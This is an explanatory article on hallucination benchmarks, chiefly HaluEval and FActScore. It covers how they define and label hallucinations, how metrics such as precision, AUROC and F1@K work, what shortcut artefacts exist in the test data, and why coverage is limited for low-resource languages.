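# Hallucination detection benchmarks such as HaluEval and FActScore, and their limits outside high-resource languages

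## What hallucination benchmarks measure

Language models write fluent text whether or not it is true. A hallucination is content produced by a language model that is false or that its source or reference does not support. A hallucination benchmark is a set of test material with a scoring rule. Two of the best known are *HaluEval* and *FACTSCORE*. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) contains 35,000 samples for testing whether models can recognise a hallucination. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a model's text into short statements and counts how many of them Wikipedia supports. Both were developed in English, as were most later benchmarks. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) describes work on other languages as much sparser and aimed mostly at languages that already have plentiful data.

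### Wrong about a source, wrong about the world

In computer vision, "hallucination" first described useful techniques such as filling in missing parts of an image, according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022). In work on text, it soon came to mean a fault. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces that sense to machine translation, where a hallucination was a translation unrelated to the source sentence.

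In the older sense, a hallucination is an error relative to a given source. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an article reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a model's summary gives the year as 2021. They call this error intrinsic because the summary contradicts its source. In a newer sense, a hallucination is a false statement about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. These are hallucinations only in the newer sense, because the prompt contained no source text for them to contradict.

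The two tests can give different results for the same sentence. If a text says Google was founded in 2001 and a model answers 1998, the answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the text, as *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) points out. In a similar example from Liu and colleagues, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might well mark that reply as a hallucination, while a researcher on question answering might not.

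Liu and colleagues propose that every benchmark should state what it takes as true, which part of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices, while a claim that nobody can settle counts as unknown. Min and colleagues are stricter. In one biography from their study, a system wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. This claim was labelled unsupported because his Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, although nothing shows it to be false. Such a rule gives true claims missing from Wikipedia the same label as claims the model invented.

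Researchers define "extrinsic" hallucination, usually paired with "intrinsic", in different ways. Ji and colleagues use the term for anything that the source neither supports nor contradicts, so an extrinsic hallucination may well be true. Kalai and colleagues use it for statements that contradict the training data or external reality, and Obaid ul Islam and colleagues use it for material that is superfluous to the task.

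*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factual error by defining it as inconsistency with the model's training data. For example, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 might be asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and name Tokyo. The answer is out of date, since Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it agrees with the training data, so the paper does not count it as a hallucination. It does count a confident description of a Hong Kong bookstore that never existed. The paper treats the two differently because a model can avoid inventing a bookstore by declining to answer, but needs newer information to correct its answer about the Olympics.

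The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because few people can search a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues build test questions from Wikipedia and assume it is in the training data. Wikipedia is therefore the reference under either definition, and the Tokyo answer is an error when checked against a current article. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that differences in scores across benchmarks partly reflect differences in definition.

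### Two questions under one name

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) sorts benchmarks by purpose. Some measure how often a subject model (the model whose output is being evaluated) hallucinates. Others measure how well a detector works. A detector is any model or procedure that judges whether an output, or part of one, is hallucinated.

FActScore measures how factually accurate a system's own text is. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies and reported the share of statements that Wikipedia supported: 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT, and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine.

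HaluEval mainly tests how well a model recognizes hallucinations. The model reads an answer, a line of dialogue or a summary, and judges whether it contains a hallucination. ChatGPT correctly judged 62.59% of the question-answering samples. This score does not measure how often ChatGPT hallucinates when it answers questions itself.

In HaluEval, human labellers found hallucinations in 977 of 5,000 ChatGPT responses, or 19.5%. Li and colleagues had picked those 5,000 user queries from a much larger set because ChatGPT's repeated answers to them agreed least, which they took as a sign of likely hallucination. The figure is therefore probably higher than the rate in ordinary use.

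Later papers classify HaluEval differently. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) lists it among 24 detection benchmarks. *OpenHalDet* (2026) groups it with datasets for studying hallucination because its creators, Li and colleagues, did not set out to compare different kinds of detector. This reason has some merit, since they tested language models by asking them to judge whether a text contained hallucinations. Other detectors compare several answers to the same question, or use the probabilities and internal states of the model that wrote the text.

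People can check every statement in a biography by hand, but Min and colleagues put the cost at $4 per text, so they also built an automatic version of FActScore. It uses a judge model, a language model that decides whether each fact has support. The judge model is effectively a hallucination detector, and its mistakes affect the subject model's score. If the judge model reads a language badly, a low score in that language may reflect the judge's errors more than the subject model's.

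### What carries the label

Benchmarks also differ in how much text each label covers. Liu and colleagues invent a news article in which TechCorp reports revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected. A model's summary begins, "TechCorp exceeded analyst expectations with Q3 revenue of $2.1 billion." If that sentence is treated as the complete response, a label can cover three different amounts of its text.

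| Unit | Labels for the sentence |
|---|---|
| Whole response | Hallucinated |
| Single fact | "TechCorp reported Q3 revenue of $2.1 billion": supported. "TechCorp exceeded analyst expectations": not supported |
| Span of words | "exceeded": hallucinated. All other words: not hallucinated |

Giving the whole response one label takes the least work and is often enough for a short answer, but it works poorly on long texts. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained about 4.4 pieces of information each, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They compare two biographies, one with 66.7% of its facts supported and the other with 10%. Both score zero if every fact must be supported. Some earlier researchers had added a label for partial support, but people disagree about what "partial" covers. Min and colleagues instead chose to label each atomic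 fact, a short statement that contains one piece of information.

Span labels are finer still and show exactly where the error is, but annotators have to agree on where each span starts and ends. In the TechCorp sentence, one person might mark "exceeded" and another "exceeded analyst expectations", though both understood the error. For HaluEval's 5,000 ChatGPT responses, annotators gave a yes or no and also listed the offending words, but the accuracy scores use only the yes or no.

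The source of the labels also matters. Gold labels come from people, and silver labels come from a model. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues had GPT-4 write and mark hallucinated answers in 30 languages, which produced silver labels for all of them, and paid for gold labels in five.

### Scoring a detector

Imagine 100 answers, 20 of them hallucinated, and a detector that flags 25.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
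|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Correct | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 15 + 70 out of 100, or 85%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, 15 out of 20, or 75%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives about 67% here. It falls sharply when either is poor.

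Accuracy overstates how well a detector works when hallucinations are rare. Of the 5,000 ChatGPT responses in HaluEval, 80.5% are labelled "no hallucination", so a program that always answered "no" would score 80.5%. The best of the eleven models that Li and colleagues tested in 2023 scored 80.4%. HaluEval's other tasks randomly use either a correct or a hallucinated version of each sample, so a program that always gave the same answer would score about 50%.

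Precision and recall can also correct a detector's count of hallucinated answers. The detector in the table flagged 25 answers. Multiplying 25 by its precision gives 15 true detections, and dividing 15 by its recall gives 20, the actual number of hallucinated answers. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues use this kind of correction to estimate how much models hallucinate in languages where nobody has checked the output by hand. The estimate will be off if the detector performs worse on real output than on the test set.

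Many detectors give each answer a suspicion score, and the user has to choose the threshold above which an answer is flagged. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates these detectors without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. For example, 20 hallucinated and 80 correct answers form 1,600 pairs, and if the hallucinated answer scores higher in 1,360 of them, AUROC is 0.85. Random scoring would average 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUROC isn't inflated when hallucinations are rare, but it doesn't help the user choose a threshold.

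Precision and recall have a different meaning in FActScore. Factual precision is the share of facts in the subject model's text that are supported by the knowledge source, which is the body of text used to check them, such as Wikipedia. Factual recall is the share of the facts a text should contain that it does contain. FActScore measures only factual precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less or by declining to answer about obscure people.

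### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language, such as English or German, has plentiful digital text, labelled data and language tools. A low-resource language has little of any of these, even if many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) opens by comparing two national languages. One had about 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, while the other had about 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles.

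Joshi and colleagues sorted the world's languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5, by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, which they used to measure unlabelled text. Class 5, with the most data, held seven languages, among them English, German and Japanese. Class 0 held 2,191 languages, or 88% of the total, with about a billion speakers and almost no labelled or unlabelled data.

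Bengali is the standard example of a language with many speakers but few resources. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) lists 228 million speakers of Bengali, 126 million of Japanese and 24 million of Dutch. Yet Joshi and colleagues put Japanese in class 5, Dutch in class 4 and Bengali in class 3, which is for languages with a strong web presence but too few labelled datasets.

Researchers use the labels "low-resource", "mid-resource" and "high-resource" more loosely than these classes. *Global MMLU* (2024), a test in 42 languages, labels classes 0 to 2 "low", class 3 "mid" and classes 4 and 5 "high", which makes Bengali mid-resource and Arabic high-resource. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also call Arabic high-resource. But *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* lists research that treats Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Japanese as low-resource, and objects that any language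 can be called that.

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers on such languages and found no common definition of the term. The papers cited shortages of money, speakers, experts, software or data, and the most common single criterion was a lack of labelled data. More than a quarter of the papers in the study's wider search used "low-resource" for a task or subject area with few labelled examples, whatever the language. Arabic, for example, can have plenty of news and encyclopaedia text but still be low-resource in this sense if it has few labelled hallucinations, which developers need to test a detector.

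## How HaluEval builds and scores its test

HaluEval has two parts. For the larger one, ChatGPT wrote 30,000 false answers, replies and summaries on request. For the smaller one, people checked 5,000 of ChatGPT's responses to general queries.

### False answers written on request

Li and colleagues took 10,000 items from each of three existing English datasets. HotpotQA supplied questions based on Wikipedia, OpenDialKG supplied conversations with the facts behind them, and CNN/Daily Mail supplied news articles with summaries. Each item already had a right answer, so ChatGPT only had to write a wrong one.

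The prompt for questions called for an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". It listed four ways to go wrong, each with an example: contradict the supplied passage, misunderstand the question, be too general or too specific, or draw a conclusion that the passage doesn't support. In one example, the passage describes U.S. Highway 60 as leading to a byway near Morehead, Kentucky, and as the historic Midland Trail. The question is which highway fits that description. The right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the false one is "U.S. Highway 70". The prompt also limited false answers to about five words more than the right one.

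For conversations, ChatGPT swapped names, for example making Steven Spielberg the director of *The Dark Knight* instead of Christopher Nolan. For summaries, it added details that the article didn't support, invented facts or contradicted the article.

ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each item, one after receiving the whole prompt at once and the other after receiving the instructions piece by piece in a conversation. To filter them, ChatGPT was shown the Highway 60 example, with 60 marked as the better answer, and was asked to pick the correct answer from the two false versions. Its choice, in effect the one it found more convincing, went into the benchmark. Li and colleagues call this method sampling-then-filtering.

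The filter keeps false answers that are hard for ChatGPT but may not be hard for other models. It also can't help when neither attempt produced a real error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the samples depends on how well ChatGPT followed complex instructions, and that they still need quality control.

### Real responses checked by people

The other 5,000 texts are responses that ChatGPT wrote without being told to make mistakes. The queries came from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions for training language models. ChatGPT answered each query three times, and a program called BERTScore measured how similar the three answers were in meaning. Li and colleagues kept the 5,000 queries with the least similar answers.

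The researchers then chose the thirty labellers whose labels in a small trial had agreed best with the researchers' own. All thirty had good English and at least an undergraduate education. Three labellers checked each response for content that was false, unverifiable or irrelevant, and the majority decided its label.

Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.811. Kappa compares how often labellers agree with how often they would agree by chance:

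κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The most reliable labels in HaluEval are the ones labellers gave to the responses, with a kappa of 0.811. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. If every labeller marked 19.5% of the responses as hallucinated, two of them would agree by chance on about 69% (0.195² + 0.805²). A kappa of 0.811 then means that they agreed on about 94%.

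The resulting rate of 19.5% is probably higher than ChatGPT's rate over all 52,000 queries, because HaluEval kept only the 5,000 with the least consistent answers. A model that knows a fact tends to repeat it, while a model that is guessing may guess differently each time, so these answers should contain more hallucinations. The rate over all 52,000 would be 1.9% if ChatGPT made no mistakes on the other 47,000, and 19.5% if it did just as badly on them. The true rate is probably between the two, but it can't be calculated from these data.

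The selection may also have worked less well than intended. "Story" was among the five most common topics in the selected queries, and three answers to a request for a story will differ even if none contains a factual error.

### What the 2023 scores meant

The table gives some of Li and colleagues' results, next to two programs that always give the same answer.

| Accuracy (%) | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | General queries |
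|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no hallucination" | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 80.46 |
| Always "hallucination" | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 19.54 |
| ChatGPT | 62.59 | 72.40 | 58.53 | 79.44 |
| InstructGPT (davinci-002) | 60.05 | 60.81 | 47.77 | 80.42 |
| InstructGPT (davinci-002) | 60.05 | 60.81 | 47.77 | 80.42 |
| Llama 2 | 49.60 | 43.99 | 49.55 | 20.46 |
| Alpaca | 6.68 | 17.55 | 20.63 | 9.54 |

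On general queries, always answering "no hallucination" would be correct for 4,023 of the 5,000 responses. InstructGPT, the best model on this task, was correct on 4,021. ChatGPT's accuracy of 79.44%, its highest score on any task, is also slightly below this baseline. Llama 2 scored close to what it would get by always answering "hallucination". A model could score near either baseline while assessing each response on its content, but accuracy alone can't rule out a bias toward one answer.

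Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of hallucinated texts that a detector flags and the share of correct texts that it passes. Any program that always gives the same answer therefore scores 50%, however rare hallucinations are.

Alpaca scored 6.68%, well below the roughly 50% that guessing would give. This is probably because many of its replies were neither a clear yes nor a clear no, and the scoring counted them as wrong.

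Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were failures to detect hallucinations. It misjudged about 4,150 of the 10,000 summaries, and 3,868 of those were hallucinated summaries that it accepted. About half the summaries it read were hallucinated, so it missed roughly three in four of the hallucinated ones. On questions, it missed 3,109 false answers, or about six in ten.

Li and colleagues tried three ways to help ChatGPT detect hallucinations. Adding facts retrieved from Wikipedia raised its accuracy on questions from 62.59% to 76.83%, but on dialogue only from 72.40% to 73.80%. Asking it to reason step by step before answering raised its accuracy on summaries slightly, from 58.53% to 61.21%, but lowered it on questions to 59.58%. A plausible reason is that the model can check a summary against the article, but reasoning can't supply a fact it doesn't know. Showing it the correct and false versions together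 and asking it to tell them apart lowered its accuracy on questions to 49.19%, about the level of chance.

Adding retrieved facts raised accuracy on general queries from 86.22% to 90.73%. That gain is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues report the same starting score as 79.44% in their main results. Always answering "no" would score between these two starting figures.

### Shortcuts in the false answers

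ChatGPT couldn't tell right answers from false ones side by side, but a far simpler program can, without reading the question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a basic statistical classifier on six surface features of an answer: its word count, average word length, variety of words, hedges such as "probably", number of negations, and whether it opened with a negation. None of these features shows whether an answer is true, yet the classifier reached 94.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval's questions.

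Length explains most of this. The false answers averaged 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the features for word count, word length and word variety, AUROC fell to 0.544, close to chance. ChatGPT evidently exceeded its limit of about five extra words, since the average gap was nearly nine. Keeping to the limit would not have solved the problem, because a false answer with five extra words would still be about three times as long as a typical right one.

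Wrong answers also tend to be longer outside HaluEval. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which documented HaluEval's length gap, found this in models' ordinary answers to questions from three other datasets. Length alone gave an average AUROC of 0.67 for a Llama model and 0.69 for a Mistral model, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy, an established detector that measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. So it can be reasonable for a detector to make some use of length. But in HaluEval, length separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and a detector that relies on it there will do much worse on real answers.

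The summaries contain a different shortcut. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024) used a second language model to calculate how probable the words in each text were. They reduced these probabilities to four numbers, such as the lowest and the average, and trained small classifiers on a tenth of the data. Accuracy reached 96% on questions and 99% on summaries even when the second model was given only the answer or summary. The classifiers couldn't have checked summaries against articles that weren't provided, so they must have relied on something about how ChatGPT wrote the false versions.

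Quevedo and colleagues were surprised enough to check whether test data had leaked into training, and found that it had not. The same code reached at most 67% on dialogue when it saw only the reply. In the dialogue data, ChatGPT mostly swapped one name for another, which probably left fewer traces to detect. On the general queries, where people had labelled real responses, one version scored 81% accuracy but an F1 of only 1%, because it had learned to label almost every response "no hallucination".

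Quevedo and colleagues conclude that HaluEval may still suit detectors that need no training on labelled examples, but some of these detectors could also benefit from HaluEval's length gap. Eigenscore, which uses a model's internal states and needs no such training, had correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 with answer length in *The Illusion of Progress*.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. HaluBench's 14,900 test items include 10,000 taken directly from HaluEval's questions, and Namjoo and colleagues' classifier reached an AUROC of 0.971 on them. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) describes a newer set of 15,443 answer pairs about company filings, in which hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones averaged 35.0.

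### What the labels leave out

In the 30,000 items that ChatGPT wrote, the label "hallucinated" means that ChatGPT was told to write something false, whether or not it did. Chen and colleagues point out that such labels can be wrong in both directions, because a model may fail to produce an error when asked for one, and the supposedly correct text may contain an error.

HaluEval's prompt for summaries includes an example article about a neglected chameleon found at Marl Park. The "hallucinated" summary gives the location as a Cardiff park, and the "right" summary gives it as Cardiff Bay, but the article in the prompt never mentions Cardiff. The "hallucinated" summary is otherwise accurate in saying that the chameleon was neglected, apparently abandoned, and put down. Under a strict rule, both summaries contain unsupported information, while under a looser one, neither has a serious error.

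ChatGPT made 5,102 of the 10,000 false answers to the questions by being too general or too specific, and some of these may be true. "A highway in Kentucky" would be a poor answer to the Highway 60 question, but it wouldn't be false. The prompt also asked for factual errors, so many of these answers are probably wrong, but a detector would lose marks for accepting any that are true. Over-specific answers may also account for part of the extra length.

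The counts for summaries are also inconsistent. Li and colleagues report that ChatGPT accepted 3,106 hallucinated summaries that add true but unsupported information, but they list only 2,614 such summaries in the whole dataset. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so their breakdown of ChatGPT's mistakes by type is unreliable.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes a different error, common when a program labels answers by comparing them with a short reference answer. If a model answers correctly and adds a true detail, a strict program marks the detail as a hallucination because it isn't in the reference. HaluEval's question set is badly suited to catching detectors that make this mistake, because its right answers are so short that they rarely include extra detail.

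A single label also doesn't show how much of a text is wrong. When asked for five important dates in US history, ChatGPT said the Declaration of Independence was signed on July 4, 1776, although most of the signing took place on August 2. Li and colleagues use the response as an example of hallucination and correct only that date. Because the whole response gets one label, it counts the same as a list of five invented dates.

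### What HaluEval 2.0 changed

The successor, HaluEval 2.0, measures how often models hallucinate in their own answers. For *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 8,770 questions on biomedicine, finance, science, education and general knowledge. The model being tested answers each question freely, so nobody has to write false answers in advance, and the length shortcut in the original question set disappears.

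GPT-4 then does the checking in two steps. It first extracts the factual statements from an answer, and then judges each as true, false or unknown. It sees all the statements together, because one often gives the context for another. Only those it judges false count as hallucinations. The benchmark reports two rates:

- The micro hallucination rate is the share of false statements in each answer, averaged over all answers.
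- The macro hallucination rate is the share of answers with at least one false statement.

Suppose a model gives two answers with five statements each, and one of the ten statements is false. The micro rate is the average of 20% and 0%, or 10%. The macro rate is 50%, because one of the two answers contains a false statement. A model that writes long answers can therefore have a high macro rate even if few of its statements are false.

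To test the method, people labelled ChatGPT's answers to 1,000 of the questions. GPT-4's judgements matched these labels in 91.5% to 94.7% of cases, depending on the subject. This is encouraging, but if most statements are true, a judge that called everything true would also match the labels most of the time.

GPT-4 also relies on what it learned in training and doesn't look anything up. If it learned the same falsehood as the subject model, it won't flag the error. If it doesn't recognise an invented book or paper, it may answer "unknown", and the invention won't count as a hallucination.

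The questions in HaluEval 2.0 were chosen the same way as in the original. ChatGPT answered each candidate question three times, and only questions whose answers fell below a similarity threshold were kept. HaluEval 2.0 can therefore compare models on difficult questions, but its hallucination rates don't describe ordinary use any better than the original 19.5% did. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to ChatGPT, because the questions were selected for the inconsistency of ChatGPT's own answers.

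### How detectors score in 2026

The original HaluEval remains in use. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) included all three of HaluEval's 10,000-item sets in a platform for testing model safety and ran it on more than 50 models. The platform averages the HaluEval result with scores from tests such as SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The combined "hallucination" score mixes how well a model spots errors in other texts with how often it makes its own.

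Bang and colleagues warn that fixed public test sets tend to end up in the training data of later models, and their own benchmark avoids this by generating new questions for each evaluation. HaluEval has been public since 2023, so a high score from a new model may partly reflect memorization.

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues compared detectors on HaluEval's questions and on natural hallucinations. Their own dataset, TRIVIA+, contains human-labelled answers from three models to questions about a supplied passage. The table shows three of the detectors: SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other answers to the same question; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simply asked for a verdict; and a small Mistral model trained on labelled examples from the benchmark it is tested on. Balanced accuracy for TRIVIA+ is calculated from the published precision and recall and the 35% of its answers that are hallucinated.

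| Detector | HaluEval F1 | HaluEval balanced accuracy | TRIVIA+ F1 | TRIVIA+ balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "hallucination" | 0.67 | 50% | 0.52 | 50% |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.87 | 87% | 0.61 | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 82% | 0.69 | 76% |
| Trained Mistral model | 0.996 | over 99% | 0.66 | 74% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the fall in F1, but part of that fall is unrelated to the detectors. F1 tends to be lower when hallucinations are rarer, and even a program that labels everything a hallucination drops from 0.67 to 0.52. On balanced accuracy, which gives a fairer comparison, Claude loses only about 5 points on natural hallucinations, SelfCheckGPT 19, and the trained model about 26. Only the trained model could learn HaluEval's shortcuts from its labels, so its large drop is expected given the length and word-probability results.

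TRIVIA+ is also harder because its passages are longer, averaging about 9,300 characters compared with 344 for HaluEval. But length can't explain the whole difference, because every detector still had an F1 between 0.70 and 0.74 on TRIVIA+ passages of under 1,000 characters. On RAGTruth, another set of natural hallucinations, about four in five of SelfCheckGPT's flags were false alarms.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82% on HaluEval when given the supporting passage. That is about 5 points higher than ChatGPT's 76.83% with retrieved facts, which is a closer comparison than the 62.59% ChatGPT scored in 2023 without the passage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and current ones may do better.

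## How FActScore turns a text into a score

Min and colleagues score a text fact by fact because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. FActScore splits each sentence into atomic facts, checks each fact against a knowledge source, and reports the share that the source supports.

### One sentence, eight facts

One sentence from a biography in the study says that the performer Ylona Garcia appeared in the TV shows *ASAP* (short for "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party"), *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, and *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera*. The sentence contains eight atomic facts, which human labellers checked against English Wikipedia.

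| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been in several TV programmes | Supported |
| Garcia was in *ASAP* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is short for "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party" | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a TV programme | Supported |
| Garcia was in *Wansapanataym Presents* | Not-supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents* is a TV programme | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not-supported |
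| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV programme | Irrelevant |

"Not-supported" covers both facts that Wikipedia contradicts and facts that it doesn't mention. "Irrelevant" marks facts that don't belong in the biography. If Garcia never appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, the fact that it is a TV show is irrelevant to her biography. The label also covers text about the wrong subject. In one biography of John Estes, a sentence described the actor William Estes, and the labellers marked all four of its facts irrelevant. Off-topic sentences like this appeared in 24.7% of PerplexityAI's biographies, 1.3% of ChatGPT's and 0.5% of InstructGPT's. PerplexityAI's rate was higher because the system often copied search results about something else.

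### The formula and its assumptions

For a response y and a knowledge source C, factual precision is:

f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that C supports) / (number of atomic facts in y)

The Garcia sentence on its own would score 4/8, or 50%. The score for a subject model M is then:

FActScore(M) = average of f(y) over the prompts that M answers

FActScore excludes refusals and gives every answered prompt the same weight, so a response with four facts affects the average as much as one with forty.

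Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula:

- Whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate.
- Every fact is equally important.
- Statements in the source don't conflict or overlap with each other.

The FActScore paper uses biographies and Wikipedia because its assumptions hold reasonably well there, but it reports exceptions. When two labellers disagreed about a fact, about 70% of the cases were open to debate and 21% were plain mistakes. Chadwick Boseman produced one music video, for example, and people can reasonably differ on whether that makes him a producer. Wikipedia also gave two different years, 2008 and 2009, for when Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See.

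The assumption that all facts are equally important is the least realistic of the three. In the Garcia sentence, spelling out an abbreviation earns as much credit as correctly naming a show she appeared in. Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore doesn't suit debatable subjects or sources that often conflict.

### What the 2023 study found

Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, sampling evenly across five levels of prominence and four world regions. They asked three systems for a biography of each person. InstructGPT drafted the lists of atomic facts, and human annotators corrected them, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test then labelled each fact.

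| | PerplexityAI | ChatGPT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 90.7% | 85.8% | 99.5% |
| Facts per response | 40.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 |
| Supported | 64.9% | 50.0% | 42.3% |
| Not-supported | 11.1% | 27.5% | 43.2% |
| Irrelevant | 14.8% | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| No answer | 9.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
| FActScore | 71.5% | 58.3% | 42.5% |
| Agreement between labellers | 88% | 90% | 96% |

The scores in the table count irrelevant facts as failures. ChatGPT's 58.3% is its share of supported facts (50.0%) divided by the share of prompts it answered (85.8%), so irrelevant facts stay in the denominator. Without them, PerplexityAI would score about 85%, ChatGPT about 65% and InstructGPT about 49%. Including them can penalize one error twice. Garcia's biography loses credit for the claim that she appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, and again for the true but irrelevant statement that it is a TV show.

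The agreement rates come from the 10% of the data that two people labelled, and they don't correct for chance. If they refer to all three labels, they correspond to kappas of roughly 0.73 for PerplexityAI, 0.82 for ChatGPT and 0.93 for InstructGPT. In that case, the labels for PerplexityAI are somewhat less reliable than HaluEval's human labels.

An unsupported fact can still be true. Min and colleagues took 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about little-known people and searched the whole web for them. They confirmed three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia didn't mention. The sample is small, but it suggests that gaps in the English Wikipedia explain only a minority of the unsupported facts.

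Newer models have replaced all three systems, so their scores are out of date. The study also found that precision falls sharply for obscure people, which affects how to read any FActScore. ChatGPT's score dropped from 80% for the most prominent group to 16% for the least prominent. PerplexityAI's fell by half, even though it could search the web. A model's overall score therefore depends heavily on who is on the list, and a list with more prominent people would have produced higher scores for all three systems.

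Facts near the end of a biography were also less accurate than facts near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggested that this is because biographies tend to open with widely repeated facts, such as nationality and profession, and because early errors lead to later ones. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested similar explanations with controlled experiments. They confirmed that longer responses have lower factual precision and found that this happens mainly because models run out of facts they can state reliably, and less because errors build up.

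### Precision without recall

Suppose a model receives three prompts. Response A contains 8 facts, 6 of them supported, so its factual precision is 0.75. Response B contains 4 facts, all supported, and scores 1.0. Response C is a refusal, so it is excluded from the average. The model's FActScore is the average of 0.75 and 1.0, or 0.875.

B outscores A, although A contains two more correct facts, and the refusal does not lower the model's score. The same thing happens with real models. Min (2023) released software that computes FActScore automatically, along with results for twelve models. Alpaca 65B scored 55.6% and Vicuna 13B scored 46.6%. But Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 facts and Vicuna's 51, so Vicuna gave roughly 24 supported facts per biography and Alpaca fewer than 10. Even after allowing for the quarter of prompts that Vicuna refused, it gave nearly twice as many supported facts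 as Alpaca. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts alongside the score.

A measure called F1@K combines these into one number. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, took it from an earlier tool called SAFE. K is the number of supported facts that a response needs for full recall:

recall = supported facts / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K combines this recall with factual precision in the usual F1 formula. A refusal or a response with no supported facts scores 0. With K = 8, the order of A and B reverses.

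| Response | Facts | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| C (refusal) | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Model average | | | 0.875 | | 0.47 |

The result depends on K. If K were 5, B would lead again, with 0.89 to A's 0.86. Song and colleagues set K for each type of text to the median number of facts per response across all the tested models, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. Adding other models to the comparison can therefore change a model's score. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5, describes K as the median number of supported facts. That number is normally lower, which makes full recall easier to reach, so F1@K scores from different papers may not be comparable.

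F1@K also favours long responses. In tests by Song and colleagues, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged about 16 sentences per response and scored 56.0, while another averaged about 9 and scored 43.5. They attribute the lower score to the shorter responses but doubt that longer is always better, especially when a question needs only a brief answer.

F1@K also doesn't measure whether a text includes the right facts. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. Every statement in it is supported, but it stops after her exclusion from the succession and leaves out how she regained her place and became queen. With enough minor details about her childhood, this biography would get full recall under F1@K. Measuring factual recall properly would require a list of the facts a good biography of her should contain.

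Min's software has a simpler remedy, a length penalty that the published formula doesn't include. It is on by default. If a response has n facts and n is below 10, the program multiplies its score by:

e^(1 − 10/n)

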